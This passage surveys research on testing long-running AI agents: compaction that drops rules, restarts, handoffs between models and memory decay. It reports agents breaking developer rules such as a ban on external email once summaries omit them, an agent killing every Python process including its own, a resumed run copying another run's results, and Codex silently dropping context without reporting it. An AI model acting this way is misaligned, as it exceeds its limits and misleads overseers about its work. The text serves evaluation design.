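Compaction may delete an instruction without changing the agent's manner. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested this with short simulated sessions. Each began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, followed by harmless work and then a request whose obvious completion would break the rule. Software checked for violations by inspecting the agent's final action, such as the address on an email, so no judge was needed.

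The main experiment had 1,323 episodes across seven models from different families, under seven conditions that included attacks and a defence. When the rule was in full view, no model broke it. After one compaction, the violation rate was 30% across 189 episodes, 27 for each model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 reached 59%, while GLM-5.1 stayed at 0%. In a larger run on five of the models, the violation rate rose by 37 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 31 to 43.

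Chen adds that compaction can be worse than never stating the rule. DeepSeek's violation rate was 59% after compaction and 37% when it was never given the rule. With 27 episodes in each group, this 22-point difference has a 95% margin of error of about 26 points, so chance could explain it.

Further experiments on GLM-5.1 provide good evidence that deleting the rule caused the violations. The model broke no rules in an uncompressed session of 5,900 tokens. It broke them in 60% of episodes when the tester gave it a summary without the rule, and in none when the tester put the rule back into the same summary. These experiments reveal little about the effect of length, because 5,900 tokens is tiny beside the 1.5 million in *CTXAgent*'s longest session. A model might still overlook a visible rule in a session that long.

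Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. DeepSeek broke the rule in 13% of episodes when it acted on GLM's summaries, compared with 93% when it acted on its own summaries. GLM broke it in 53% of episodes when it acted on DeepSeek's summaries. GLM's perfect score in the main test therefore came mostly from writing good summaries, and a developer who switched to a cheaper model for summarising could lose that performance without changing the agent.

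Violations rose by 50 points for local rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 for general safety rules, such as protecting secret keys, which models tend to follow without a reminder. A standard safety test could therefore miss the loss of rules that a company has added. As the word limit for summaries fell from 300 to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. In a test of repeated compaction, violations reached 78% after four rounds.

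*The Missing Boundary* (2026) supports the same explanation. It compared how models behaved when given full histories, summaries that kept the user's restrictions, and summaries that omitted them. Every model stayed within its limits in the first two conditions, but violations rose substantially when the summaries omitted the restrictions.

One remedy is to pin the rule, meaning that the harness copies it word for word into the context after every compaction. This took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero. Agents with a pinned rule also completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was only visible in the history. Another method, which always keeps the oldest turn, also prevented violations, but only because the rule came first in these sessions, so it would not protect a rule that the developer adds at turn 80.

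Pinning can also preserve an instruction for too long. If the developer's instruction to skip the slow tests for one afternoon is pinned, the agent could still be following it much later in the session. A test of pinning should include rules that expire or that the user cancels, and check that the agent stops following them.

Ordinary benchmarks may do little to reveal these problems. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that no method consistently beat letting the agent write its own summary, even when the full earlier history stayed available in a file. Methods that discarded more lowered some models' scores by up to 20 points on PaperBench, a test of reproducing AI research, but had no effect on others. Task success is also weak evidence that an agent has retained its restrictions, since an agent can complete the task of emailing a contract even if it sends it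 to the wrong company.

A tester comparing summaries also needs to repeat both the summary and the run that follows it, because the agent may write a poor summary by chance or make a poor choice after a good one. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) holds each summary fixed and continues from it three times. A tester can extend this by having the agent write, say, five summaries from the same point and continuing from each four times. If all four runs from one summary fail while the other summaries usually lead to success, that summary is probably the problem.

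### Many tasks without a reset

Most agent benchmarks clear everything between tasks. *No Reset* (Froger et al., 2026), as described in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* (Voss, 2026), removed that reset. It built task sequences from two existing benchmarks, so that conversation history, memory, files and the effects of earlier actions carried forward. The benchmarks were SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, and GAIA2, which *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews et al., 2026) had introduced to test agents in environments that change independently of what the agent does.

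Agents that did well on separate tasks became noticeably less reliable as history and errors accumulated. The researchers then used sequential reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent over a series of linked tasks rather than for isolated ones, as ordinary reinforcement learning does. This made agents more reliable in continuous work, and the improvement carried over to kinds of tasks they had not been trained on. Voss gives the direction of these results but not their size.

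To show that such training improves an agent's handling of history, a tester has to run both the trained and untrained agents with and without resets. Suppose training raises success in long sequences from 40% to 55% and success on fresh tasks from 60% to 75%. The agent has become better at the tasks, but it still loses 20 points when its history accumulates. If success on fresh tasks had stayed at 60%, the loss would have shrunk to five points, suggesting that the agent had become better at handling its history.

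*Beyond Compaction* (2026) ran whole benchmarks, including the 89 tasks of Terminal Bench 2.0, in one unbroken session and compared the results with those from fresh sessions for each task. In this design, the last task always has the longest history before it. A tester should shuffle the task order between sessions so that a hard task near the end is not mistaken for a decline in performance.

Accumulated state can also help. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), all five agents reached good solutions sooner on average when they kept their state between research tasks. The benefit to the final result varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained enough to nearly match Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, the strongest agents when state was reset between tasks.

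*LongDS-Bench* (2026) suggests that the value of a reset depends on how well the work is going. It cleared the agent's environment once during long data-analysis tasks and compared the later turns with those of an uninterrupted run. Resets improved results on tasks where the uninterrupted run had done badly and worsened them where it had done well. Part of this pattern may be regression to the mean, because the paper used the same uninterrupted scores both to group the tasks and as the baseline. If a task's score varies by chance between 20% and 60%, a run that happens to score 20% puts the task in the weak group, and almost any second run will look like an improvement. Grouping the tasks by their scores in a separate uninterrupted run would remove this bias.

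On the same benchmark, agents took 4.3 fewer steps per turn late in a task than early on. Some of that drop may be efficiency, since an agent that has already loaded and cleaned the data has less to do. The paper suggests that agents were also exploring and checking less, which would make early errors harder to catch. Counting checks separately from other steps would show how much of the drop came from agents checking their work less.

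Agents can also stop working. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), coding agents that ran for tens of hours became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops, even with compaction. Starting a new session every hour from saved notes helped. However, the harness sent the same request to continue each time an agent tried to finish, and a context full of identical messages may encourage repetition. Varying the message would test whether it contributed to the loops.

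### Why a final balance is not enough

Business simulations are among the longest continuous tests of agents. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent runs a simulated vending machine over roughly two thousand messages, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most capable model in the original study, had runs that failed badly. Typically, the agent misread its situation, for example by believing that an order had already arrived, and then got stuck in irrelevant loops or gave up. Performance generally stagnated well after the context window had filled, so the failures were not directly related to a full window.

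Vending-Bench 2 extends the simulation to a year and adds suppliers who try to take advantage of the agent. In a related version, the Arena, several agents compete, each running one vending machine. Newer simulations cover online shops, supermarkets and larger vending businesses. Most score an agent mainly by the money it has made, which is a sensible measure of overall success but makes it hard to find out what went wrong.

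Consider an agent that starts with $500. If its money grows by gₘ in month m, the balance after a year is

500 × (1 + g₁) × (1 + g₂) × … × (1 + g₁₂).

Suppose an agent starts the year with $500, and its balance grows by 10% in each of eleven months and halves in the other. The final balance is about $713 whichever month was the bad one. A loss in January followed by eleven good months suggests that the agent recovered from an early mistake, while a loss in December might be the first sign that its behaviour was breaking down. Evaluators who see only the final balance can't tell which of these happened.

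Luck also affects the final balance. As *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) points out, language models write the suppliers' replies in both versions of Vending-Bench, so the same agent can get different offers in different runs. An agent that forgets its agreements may therefore finish richer than a careful planner because it got better offers. *E-Commerce Bench* makes the suppliers' costs and prices reproducible, which removes much of this variation. When agents compete, each one's balance also depends on how well the others play.

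*AutoVend* (2026) points out that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail, and measures performance on separate parts of the business over time. A tester can go further by copying the agent at months 1, 6 and 12 and giving every copy the same trading day, with the same cash, stock and offers. Because the conditions are identical, bad luck earlier in the year can't explain worse decisions by the month-12 copy. The tester should also compare the agent's statements with the simulation's records to see whether it reports its orders accurately and keeps its agreements.

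When a run collapses, the tester can return to a copy from just before the first mistake. Suppose the agent wrongly believes that a delivery has arrived. One copy continues unchanged, and another receives a message with the correct delivery date. If the corrected copies usually recover, the agent can plan but had lost track of the facts. If they keep ordering stock that they can't afford to hold, the agent's planning is also at fault. Each version needs several runs, preferably with scripted suppliers, so that the tester doesn't mistake a lucky offer for a recovery.

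## Testing what survives a restart

A restart test measures how well the coding assistant continues an unfinished job the next morning, when its new session has only what the harness gives it.

### Four kinds of restart

| Restart | What the new session receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| With full history | The files and the whole earlier transcript | The transcript is long and expensive to read |
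| From notes | The files and a record that someone wrote for the purpose | The record may be incomplete or wrong |
| From files alone | The files and the original request | Nothing explains why the files changed or what has already failed |
| With another model | Any of the above | The new model may be weaker, or may use the same material differently |

Even a full transcript doesn't restore everything. A program the assistant started may have crashed overnight, or may still be running when the new session starts a second copy.

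When another model takes over a job, it often also gets different information about the work so far. If the assistant's usual model finishes 70% of interrupted jobs with the full history and a second model finishes 55% from notes, the notes may be poor or the second model may be a worse programmer. To find out which, the tester needs to run both models with the full history and with the notes. The same applies when a provider replaces the model inside a memory system that has been running for months.

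### Restart loss

Restart loss is the performance of an uninterrupted system minus the performance of a restarted one at the same total budget:

L = U(B) − R(B).

B is the budget in tokens, money or time, U(B) is the average score of runs that never stop, and R(B) is the average score of runs that stop and restart. The budget has to cover the work before the stop, writing and reading the notes, and the work afterwards. With a budget of 2 million tokens, an assistant that uses 800,000 before the stop and 50,000 on its notes has 1,150,000 left. If the tester gave the new session another 2 million, the extra tokens could hide a real drop in score caused by the restart.

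To measure restart loss, the tester copies the assistant at the moment of interruption, lets some copies continue and restarts the others in different ways. Suppose 70% of the continuing copies finish the job, compared with 66% of those restarted with full history, 60% with notes and 45% with files alone. The restart losses are then 4, 10 and 25 percentage points, so restarting with notes rather than files alone reduces the loss by 15 points. Restart loss can be negative, because a fresh start sometimes helps an assistant whose history is full of mistakes.

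Hunt, Nguyen and Gill (2026), in *The Agent Board*, propose a related measure called the handoff tax, which counts the extra turns and tokens that a fresh agent needs compared with one that has the full history. This extra work lowers the success rate when the budget is tight but may not affect it when the budget is generous. In that case, a tester who records only success will miss the extra work.

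### Success, repeated work and broken commitments

A restarted assistant can finish a job and still handle the restart badly. It might spend an hour rediscovering why a library upgrade failed, or send customers a second notice about the same outage. It might also work quickly but skip the full test suite it had promised to run. A success rate would count these runs the same as clean ones.

To measure repeated work, a tester compares the actions before and after the restart. Some repetition is sensible, such as rerunning the tests before relying on yesterday's result. But rereading forty files wastes tokens, and paying an invoice twice does real damage. The tester should decide in advance which actions the new session may repeat, and count harmful repetitions separately.

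To test commitments, the tester lists the promises and limits in force when the session stops, then counts how often the assistant keeps them in the new session when they apply. Suppose the assistant has agreed to run the full test suite before declaring a job finished. If it declares the job finished in 20 of 50 restarted runs, and runs the suite first in 12 of those, it has kept the commitment 60% of the time, since the commitment never applied in the other 30 runs.

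### A reset conversation and a continuous one

*Redundancy-as-Masking* (Yaman Kayadibi, 2025), a small study, compares resetting a conversation with continuing it. Kayadibi told ChatGPT-5.0 to answer "Monday" to any question about the day and to give the number of the experiment, counting up from 1. The first phase had 20 sessions over ten days, each on a new conversation page. The second had another 20 sessions over ten days, all on one page. The questions alternated between English and Turkish.

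On the continuous page, ChatGPT gave the right day and experiment number all 20 times. With new pages, it still answered "Monday" every time but gave the right experiment number only in the first session.

Yaman Kayadibi converts these answers into an Artificial Age Score, in which an answer with accuracy x has the penalty

φ(x) = −log₂((x + ε)/(1 + ε)).

With ε set to one millionth, a right answer scores 0 and a wrong one about 19.9. The counter's average in the reset sessions is about 18.9. Setting ε to one thousandth would halve that average to about 9.5 without changing any answers, so the score adds nothing to the plain result of 1 right answer in 20.

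The result is unsurprising because ChatGPT could read the last number on the continuous page and add one, while a truly blank page contains no number to continue from. It is harder to explain why ChatGPT produced "Monday" on blank pages on ten successive days. Either the new sessions received the instruction again or some information carried over, perhaps through ChatGPT's saved memory. The study does not report whether that feature was on. A tester should check for carried-over information by asking the same questions from a new account.

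The study covers one model and two trivial facts, and it ran the two conditions one after the other instead of mixing them. It also dates the sessions to 2024, a year before GPT-5 came out, which is probably a misprint. The study is best read as an illustration of the design.

### What an agent leaves out of its notes

Hunt and colleagues built a shared task board where agents leave work for one another. An agent that has to wait for something, such as an overnight job, writes a note on the board and ends its turn. When the job finishes, the agent can resume from the note instead of rereading its history.

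They tested this idea in a small simulation with one inexpensive language model. The agent moved 10, 50 or 200 database tables one at a time, and partway through, it discovered a batch-size setting that it had to keep using. It then started a job lasting several hours and stopped. When it resumed, it had to report the job's ID, the number of tables it had moved, the next table in the plan and the batch-size setting. A run succeeded only if all four answers were right.

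| Information at the restart | Successes with 10 tables | With 50 tables | With 200 tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Note of the agent's own choosing | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Note written from a checklist | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Vague note or no note | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

When the agent chose what to write in its note, it had been told only that the reader would not see the conversation. The longer the history, the more often it left the number of tables it had moved out of the note. In 17 of the 19 failures with 200 tables, the resumed agent got the other three answers right and left the count blank. One of the remaining two runs gave a wrong count, and the grader could not read the other run's output.

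An agent with the full history can work out the count from the transcript, but an agent with only the note can't. In a real migration, the agent with only the note could probably check the database to see which tables had moved. A tester should therefore separate facts that also exist in the files from facts that exist only in the conversation. The coding assistant can find the project's indentation style in the code, but if its notes omit the developer's reason for rejecting an earlier design, it can't recover that reason from the project.

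The checklist removed the problem, but it listed the same four facts that the test covered. The perfect scores show that a short note can replace a long history when the writer knows what the reader will need, but not that a general checklist would cover an unexpected question. To test whether it would, one person could write the checklist and another, who hasn't seen it, could choose the questions. With 20 runs per condition, even a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate as low as 84%.

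With 200 tables, the checklist note also used more tokens overall than the full history. It shortened the resuming prompt from 8,308 tokens to 639, but the agent had to read its history to write the note, which brought the total to 10,978 tokens, compared with 9,401 for the full history. The note would use fewer tokens overall if the agent resumed from it a second time, provided that nothing important had changed in between.

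A record can also be false. Hunt and colleagues examined 16 jobs that agents had delegated to other agents on a live board, most of them to compile documents. Three ended in errors, but the system marked all three as done because it did so whenever a worker stopped. One of these workers had left some usable files but no report. The agent that had asked for the work corrected two defects in the source and wrote instructions for a second worker, including which package archive had worked. The handoff was useful, but an agent relying on the status alone would have had no reason to look for unfinished work. Restart tests should include some notes with false entries to see whether the new session checks them.

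### What files alone do not explain

A coding agent can recover a lot from the code, but doing so takes extra work. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured that work by interrupting an agent built on the open-weight model Qwen during 75 software repairs. The repairs came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues with hidden tests, and would take a person between 15 minutes and four hours. Each repair had up to three interruption points, which came after the first edit to the source code, after the next test result, and after the first edit in response to a failed test. Only 31 repairs reached the third point, so there were 181 interruption points in all.

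At each point they froze the files and gave successors the original request, either alone or with the full trace of earlier actions, summary notes, or structured notes with fixed fields such as changed files, test results and remaining doubts. Qwen, Gemma and Devstral each took over from every point under all four conditions, for a total of 2,172 main runs. They told every successor to treat the inherited information as evidence to check.

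The table gives the median number of agent events (model actions and tool results) and the share of runs that passed the hidden tests.

| Information beyond the files | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 events, 46.4% solved | 49 events, 42.5% solved | 175 events, 34.3% solved |
| Full trace | 41 events, 52.5% solved | 21 events, 49.2% solved | 73 events, 49.2% solved |
| Summary notes | 53 events, 51.4% solved | 33 events, 44.2% solved | 123 events, 43.6% solved |
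| Structured notes | 55 events, 50.8% solved | 39 events, 43.6% solved | 125 events, 44.8% solved |

The extra information cut median events by 20% to 59% and median prompt tokens by 42% to 63%. Even the full trace, which made the first prompt about twelve times longer, reduced total prompt tokens because the successor had less to rediscover. The share of tasks solved improved less, by 1.1 to 14.9 percentage points.

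To test these differences, KC and Budathoki paired each run that had extra information with the files-only run from the same interruption point and the same successor. Both runs in a pair inherit identical code, so an easy repair can't make one condition look better than another. When Qwen received the full trace, both runs had the same outcome in 158 of the 181 pairs. Only the run with the trace succeeded in 17 pairs, and only the files-only run succeeded in 6. The trace therefore produced a net gain of 11 pairs, or 6.1 percentage points.

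Five of the nine comparisons of solved tasks were statistically significant at the 5% level. After a standard correction for making nine comparisons, only Devstral's three gains would remain significant. The evidence for savings in effort is stronger, though the headline percentages overstate their size. Qwen's 59% reduction compares the medians of two groups of runs, whereas the 95% interval for its reductions within pairs is 42% to 50%. For Gemma with structured notes, which had the smallest saving, the interval is 1% to 18%. Pairs in which the successor did more work lower the within-pair figures disproportionately, because an increase can exceed 100% but a reduction cannot.

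The solved rates also include cases where the repair was already finished and the successor only had to leave it alone. At 61 of the 181 points, the code already passed the hidden tests when the first agent stopped. These points account for 54 of Qwen's 84 successes with files alone. At the 110 points where work remained and nothing that had previously worked was broken, successors given only the files solved between 13.6% and 23.6% of tasks, while those given the best kind of extra information solved between 23.6% and 28.2%.

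Some successors broke code that was already correct. When Devstral was given only the files, its final repair failed at 14 of the 61 points where the inherited code had passed. When it also had summary notes, this happened at only one. Noting that the work is finished can therefore be as valuable as noting what remains.

No format was best in every task. In one task only the full trace led to a solution, and in another only the structured notes did. In a third, the structured notes left it unclear whether the tests had passed, and the successor using them failed, while successors with the full trace or a summary succeeded. KC and Budathoki also found that some successors kept following a mistaken interpretation in the notes.

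A further experiment used each of the three models as both first agent and successor, with 510 interruption points and 6,120 runs. In all nine combinations, successors with the full trace needed fewer events than those with files alone. Devstral needed a median of 95 events to continue from its own traces, 97 from Gemma's and 73 from Qwen's, so there is no sign that its own traces were easier for it to use. But the first agents had done different amounts of work before they stopped, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model compatibility.

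None of these figures measures restart loss, because the study reports no success rate for uninterrupted runs. The successors' totals also leave out the writing of the notes. The study does show that a successor given only the files repeats a good deal of work, even when the final success rate hardly changes.

### When another model takes over

*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) studies handoffs between models more directly. Its benchmark, HSC-Bench, has 1,039 tasks and gives six receiving models the same unfinished work. In 300 tasks, the receiving model reads part of a recorded coding session and identifies the code that matters to the problem. The other 739 are synthetic tasks in which the model continues a conversation, a job with an order-service tool or a report on coding work.

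For the main comparison, a receiver got either the most recent part of the transcript or a structured record, written by GPT-4.1, of facts, decisions, completed actions and remaining work. The two versions had the same number of visible tokens, so neither had an advantage from being longer. On the continuation tasks, receivers were also tested with the full history.

The evidence score in the table is line-F1, which combines the share of the receiver's chosen lines that are correct with the share of the correct lines it chose. Each continuation task has 8 to 17 yes-or-no criteria. The mean score is the average share of criteria met, and the full-pass rate is the share of tasks on which the receiver met every criterion.

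| Receiving model | Evidence score, structured record | Mean continuation score, structured record | Full-pass rate: recent transcript | Full-pass rate: structured record | Full-pass rate: full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.229 | 92.76 | 44.7% | 52.1% | 57.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.263 | 91.05 | 41.1% | 50.2% | 52.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.250 | 89.84 | 36.7% | 47.2% | 51.6% |
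| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.189 | 89.54 | 35.0% | 47.2% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 0.261 | 85.83 | 30.7% | 42.9% | 53.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.192 | 79.45 | 27.5% | 36.5% | 42.2% |

Structured records improved evidence scores for all six models. They kept 93% of the relevant file paths the first agent had come across, compared with 13% for the recent transcript. But the models that were best at finding evidence were not always best at continuing the work. Gemini came within 0.002 of the top evidence score but ranked fifth at continuing, while GPT-5.4 ranked fourth at finding evidence and first at continuing. Claude did well at both. One set of tasks uses real code and the other uses invented scenarios, so the change in rankings may partly reflect the difference in material.

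The last two columns roughly show what the structured record loses. Replacing the full history with the record lowered the full-pass rate by 1.9 points for Claude and by 11 for Gemini, with the other models in between. These drops only approximate the loss from a restart, because the receivers hadn't done the earlier work and the full history takes more tokens to read. GPT-5, which had done that work, passed 53.0% of tasks when it continued from the full history. GPT-5.4 passed 57.9% from the same history, so handing off to a stronger model can more than make up for any difficulty in taking over another model's work.

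Missing history explains only some of the failures. When GPT-5.4 received the correct final state of each task, its full-pass rate rose to 85.3%. With the full history, it often had the necessary information but failed to work out what followed from it.

The form of the record mattered too. GPT-5.4's mean score was 5.4 points lower with prose summaries than with structured records. But the comparison was uneven, because some summaries had been cut short and GPT-4.1 had extra information about the required report when it wrote structured records for the coding tasks. On 429 tasks without either problem, the gap was still 3.0 points. In KC and Budathoki's experiment, by contrast, summaries and structured notes worked about equally well, perhaps because those successors could inspect the code for whatever the records left out.

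#### Why Kimi K2's two scores moved in opposite directions

When structured records replaced recent transcripts, Kimi K2's mean score fell from 82.78 to 79.45, but its full-pass rate rose from 27.5% to 36.5%, a gain of 67 tasks. A smaller example shows how the two measures can move in opposite directions. A model that meets nine of ten criteria on each of ten tasks has a mean score of 90 and a full-pass rate of zero. If it then meets all ten criteria on six tasks but only six criteria on the other four tasks, its mean falls to 84 and its full-pass rate rises to 60%.

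Kimi's scores rose by 6.1 points on conversational tasks and fell by 9.4 on tool tasks. Users who can easily fix a nearly complete job might prefer the recent transcript, while those who need jobs with no mistakes might prefer the structured record.

That preference depends heavily on what counts as a mistake. Li and colleagues repeated the analysis, also requiring the order's status to be right in a second field of the report. Kimi's gain of 9.1 points in the full-pass rate became a loss of 5.3, although the 95% interval runs from a loss of 10.3 to a gain of 0.7. The result turned negative for every model except GPT-5.4. Because missing any single criterion prevents a full pass, the tester should set the criteria before the test and report which ones cause the failures.

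#### Recording an action and repeating it

The tool tasks show why repeated work needs to be measured separately from correct reporting. In many of them, the first agent had already updated a delivery address and the receiver only had to report the result. Averaged over the six models, structured records raised correct reporting of completed actions from 77.3% to 87.3%, but the share of runs that kept to the limit of one update call hardly changed (95.5% to 95.3%).

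In 19 of these tasks, both the transcript and the structured record clearly stated that the update was complete. The receivers repeated the update in 2 of 114 runs with structured records and in none of the 114 with transcripts. Both repetitions occurred on the same task, so there is too little evidence to attribute them to the format, but they show that a correct record can fail to prevent a repeated action. Qwen repeated the update and then never submitted the report.

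Setting the same address twice is harmless, but issuing the same refund twice loses money, so a test of an assistant with access to payments needs far more than 114 runs to show that such errors are rare. Even with no failures in 114 runs, the true error rate could be as high as about 3%.

### When the resume procedure fails

All these experiments assume that the new session receives what the tester intended. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) found in *ResearchGym* that ensuring this often takes work. Their benchmark gives agents AI research problems from published papers, in runs that last 12 to 24 hours. Rate limits, network failures and machine crashes interrupted the runs, and each of the three agents needed a different resume procedure.

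For their own agent, they saved the whole transcript after every turn and loaded it into the new session. If a crash had left a tool call without a result, they removed that call so that the model would not wait for an answer. But the call may have taken effect before the crash, leaving the agent with no record of a change it made. A tester can check for this by stopping the assistant just after it sends a command, then seeing whether it inspects the result or sends the command again in the new session.

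Because Claude Code's built-in resume function did not work reliably at the time, Garikaparthi and colleagues copied the earlier replies and tool results into the first prompt of a new session. They cut the text if it exceeded 140,000 characters, and in those cases it would be inaccurate to call the session a restart with full history.

A more serious fault in Codex was that, after repeated connection errors, it could open a new thread, lose all its context, and carry on without reporting an error. The researchers watched for a failed turn followed by a thread with a different ID. When they saw this, they stopped Codex and resumed the original thread. Without that check, a tester might have mistaken the loss of context for a decline over a long session.

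They also carried each run's earlier costs into the resumed session, including estimated costs for calls still pending at the crash. Otherwise, every interruption would have given the agent extra budget, so agents that crashed more often would have had more to spend.

In one experiment, researchers resumed the best run on each task with another 12 hours and $10. The extra budget did not improve the results, and the agents spent much of it on retries. There were no uninterrupted 24-hour runs of the same agent for comparison, so the experiment can't show whether the restart hurt the results or the agent would have stopped improving anyway.

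Several resumed Claude Code runs went wrong in ways that a restart test should look for. In one, the training crashed and its log stopped changing at 12:57. Over the next eight hours, the agent checked the log at least six times, noticed that the time had not changed, and decided that the computer was probably delaying the output. In another, the agent found duplicate Python processes and tried to clean up by stopping every Python process on the machine, including its own. Agents made similar monitoring mistakes in runs with no recorded restart, so the interruption may not have caused these errors. But after a restart, an agent is more likely to find processes that it doesn't remember starting. A harness can help by listing them and allowing the agent to stop only its own.

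A third resumed run found folders left by earlier runs of the same task and copied their computed results into its own workspace. The researchers discovered this during early testing and isolated the workspaces for the final runs. In a files-alone test, a leftover folder would make it look as if a restart lost almost nothing, so each restarted copy needs a workspace containing only its own files.

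## How performance changes over many sessions

The developer's coding assistant restarts every morning, so over a month it saves, loads and rewrites its notes about twenty times. Each restart may go well even as the notes slowly get worse. A rewrite can drop a detail, new entries pile up beside similar old ones, and notes go out of date as the project changes. To detect this, a tester has to run a long series of sessions and repeat the same questions throughout.

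### Planted facts and repeated questions

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) presents AgingBench, a benchmark for measuring how performance changes over many sessions. The November 2026 revision covers about 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions each, with six scenarios, ten memory systems and six models from the GPT and Claude families. The scenarios involve a researcher's papers, a user's lifestyle, a company's project decisions, software planning, a personal notebook, and a mixture of travel, shopping and email.

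The model's weights stay fixed, and the memory changes after each session according to the rule

M(t+1) = U(M(t), H(t)).

M(t) is the memory at the start of session t, H(t) is the dialogue of that session, and U is the method the memory system uses to update its memory. One system adds the whole dialogue to an archive, another extracts facts from it, and a third has a model rewrite the entire memory. In the main experiments, the researchers question the agent at ten checkpoints between sessions 8 and 50, with its memory frozen.

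Software generates each history from a dependency graph, which links successive versions of a fact, facts that the agent must combine to answer one question, and similar facts that it might confuse. In one lifestyle history, the user mentions a library membership number, 46912, in session 1, and later sessions contain twelve other people's numbers, including an uncle's. An agent that gives the uncle's number when asked for the user's has confused two similar facts. The user also changes coworking spaces throughout the history, so an agent that names an earlier one as the current space is out of date.

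The graph also supplies the correct answer at every checkpoint, so simple rules can grade the answers. When Zhu and colleagues gave a strong model the whole history, it answered 99% of the questions correctly. A separate audit by the same model flagged 3.7% of the questions as possibly flawed. Flawed questions are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the large declines below.

### Four causes of decline

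Zhu and colleagues distinguish four causes and measure each separately:

- compression, the share of early facts missing from memory at the last checkpoint;
- interference, the fall in accuracy on facts that are still in memory;
- revision, the share of changed facts for which the agent gives a version other than the current one;
- maintenance, the extra share of stored facts that disappears after an event such as a model replacement, compared with a run without that event.

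The table shows the first three for five memory systems that used GPT-6-luna both to write the memory and to answer questions.

| Memory system | Facts missing at session 50 | Fall in accuracy on stored facts | Changed facts answered with another version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw retrieval (archive of every exchange) | 0% | 37 points | 54% |
| MemoryOS (pages, topic summaries and a user profile) | 0% | 22 points | 85% |
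| SimpleMem (short extracted entries) | 0% | 11 points | 9% |
| Self-managed notebook | 9% | 3 points | 6% |
| Consolidating (latest session plus a summary) | 97% | 17 points | 4% |

Raw retrieval searches an archive that keeps everything, including every outdated value, and often fails to return the current one. The consolidating memory usually has the latest value but loses almost everything the user mentioned only once.

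The test's design exaggerates the consolidating memory's strength. Each changing fact has 24 versions in 50 sessions, so a new version arrives about every two sessions and is often still in the latest dialogue. Few facts about a software project change that fast. The revision measure also counts an answer as wrong only if it names another version, so an agent that has forgotten the fact and says so gets a perfect score. The interference figure for this system is also uncertain, because only about four of the 144 sampled facts (eight per history, with three histories per scenario) were still in memory at session 50.

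Zhu and colleagues conclude that no memory system is best on all four measures, which makes an overall ranking hard to interpret. This is correct, but the trade-off is often small with newer models. With Claude Haiku 5.5, SimpleMem and the self-managed notebook each lost 6 points or less on every measure. With the older GPT-4o-mini, the notebook lost 76% of the facts and gave another version of half of the changed facts.

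### What a better model improves

Of these systems, the self-managed notebook is the most similar to the coding assistant's notes. After every session, the model adds, rewrites and deletes short entries. The next table shows accuracy on the early facts at sessions 8 and 50.

| Memory | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-6-luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | 93% → 8% | 100% → 94% | 97% → 97% |
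| Raw retrieval | 95% → 58% | 99% → 62% | 98% → 69% |
| Self-managed notebook | 48% → 19% | 90% → 87% | 97% → 92% |
| Consolidating | 52% → 7% | 49% → 2% | 91% → 8% |

At session 8, Haiku's four memories scored from 91% to 98%, so a test that ended there would have shown little difference between them. By session 50, the consolidating memory's score had fallen to 8%.

A better model helps most when the model itself performs the step that was failing. It writes a better notebook and finds facts more reliably in a long context. It helps much less with raw retrieval, because the search index determines what the model reads. Newer models do very well when they read the full history at 50 sessions, or about 122,000 tokens, but the 200-session histories are almost four times as long.

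Users may not notice the decline in raw retrieval. As similar facts accumulated, GPT-4o-mini rarely said it did not know and increasingly gave another person's value. The instructions asked for only a name or number, which discouraged it from expressing doubt, so it might do so more often in ordinary conversation.

Some questions remain hard even when the model has the full history. In 200-session runs by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-6-luna named the current value of a changing fact 94% of the time after six versions and 83% after thirty. Its accuracy at counting the versions fell from 92% with six to 6% with thirty. With raw retrieval, it never counted thirty versions correctly. A memory system could avoid this problem by updating a counter whenever the value changes, so that the model doesn't have to count old messages.

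### How two memories lost the same fact

In session 4 of one history, the user mentions being loyal to the cosmetics brand VelvetEssence. GPT-6-luna's summary kept this fact through session 30, but as the summary grew, the line moved from 40% of the way through the text to 93%. The software limited the summary to 2% of the history's word count and cut off the end if a second attempt was still too long. From session 31 to session 35, it cut between 159 and 630 words each time, and the brand disappeared from the summary.

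This loss came partly from the cutting rule. A harness that rejected an overlong summary, or kept important facts at the top, might have preserved the brand with the same model.

GPT-4o-mini's notebook lost the fact in a different way. The model first recorded VelvetEssence as a store instead of a cosmetics brand, so by session 12 it answered with a neighbour's favourite brand. After session 24, a single update deleted 86 notes and left five. From session 40 on, the model confidently named a brand that the user's old roommate liked. A tester can catch a deletion like this without asking the model any questions, by recording how many notes each update removes.

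### Replacing the model that writes the memory

A provider may replace the model while keeping a user's memory store. To measure the effect, Zhu and colleagues let one model build a memory for 30 sessions, then had another model from the same family do all further writing. The original model still answered the questions, so any difference from the uninterrupted run came from the writing. The table shows the change in the share of early facts lost by session 50. A minus sign means the replacement reduced the loss.

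| Memory | GPT-4o-mini, then GPT-6-luna | GPT-6-luna, then GPT-4o-mini | Haiku 5.5, then Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5, then Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-managed notebook | −21 points | +18 points | 0 | −1 point |
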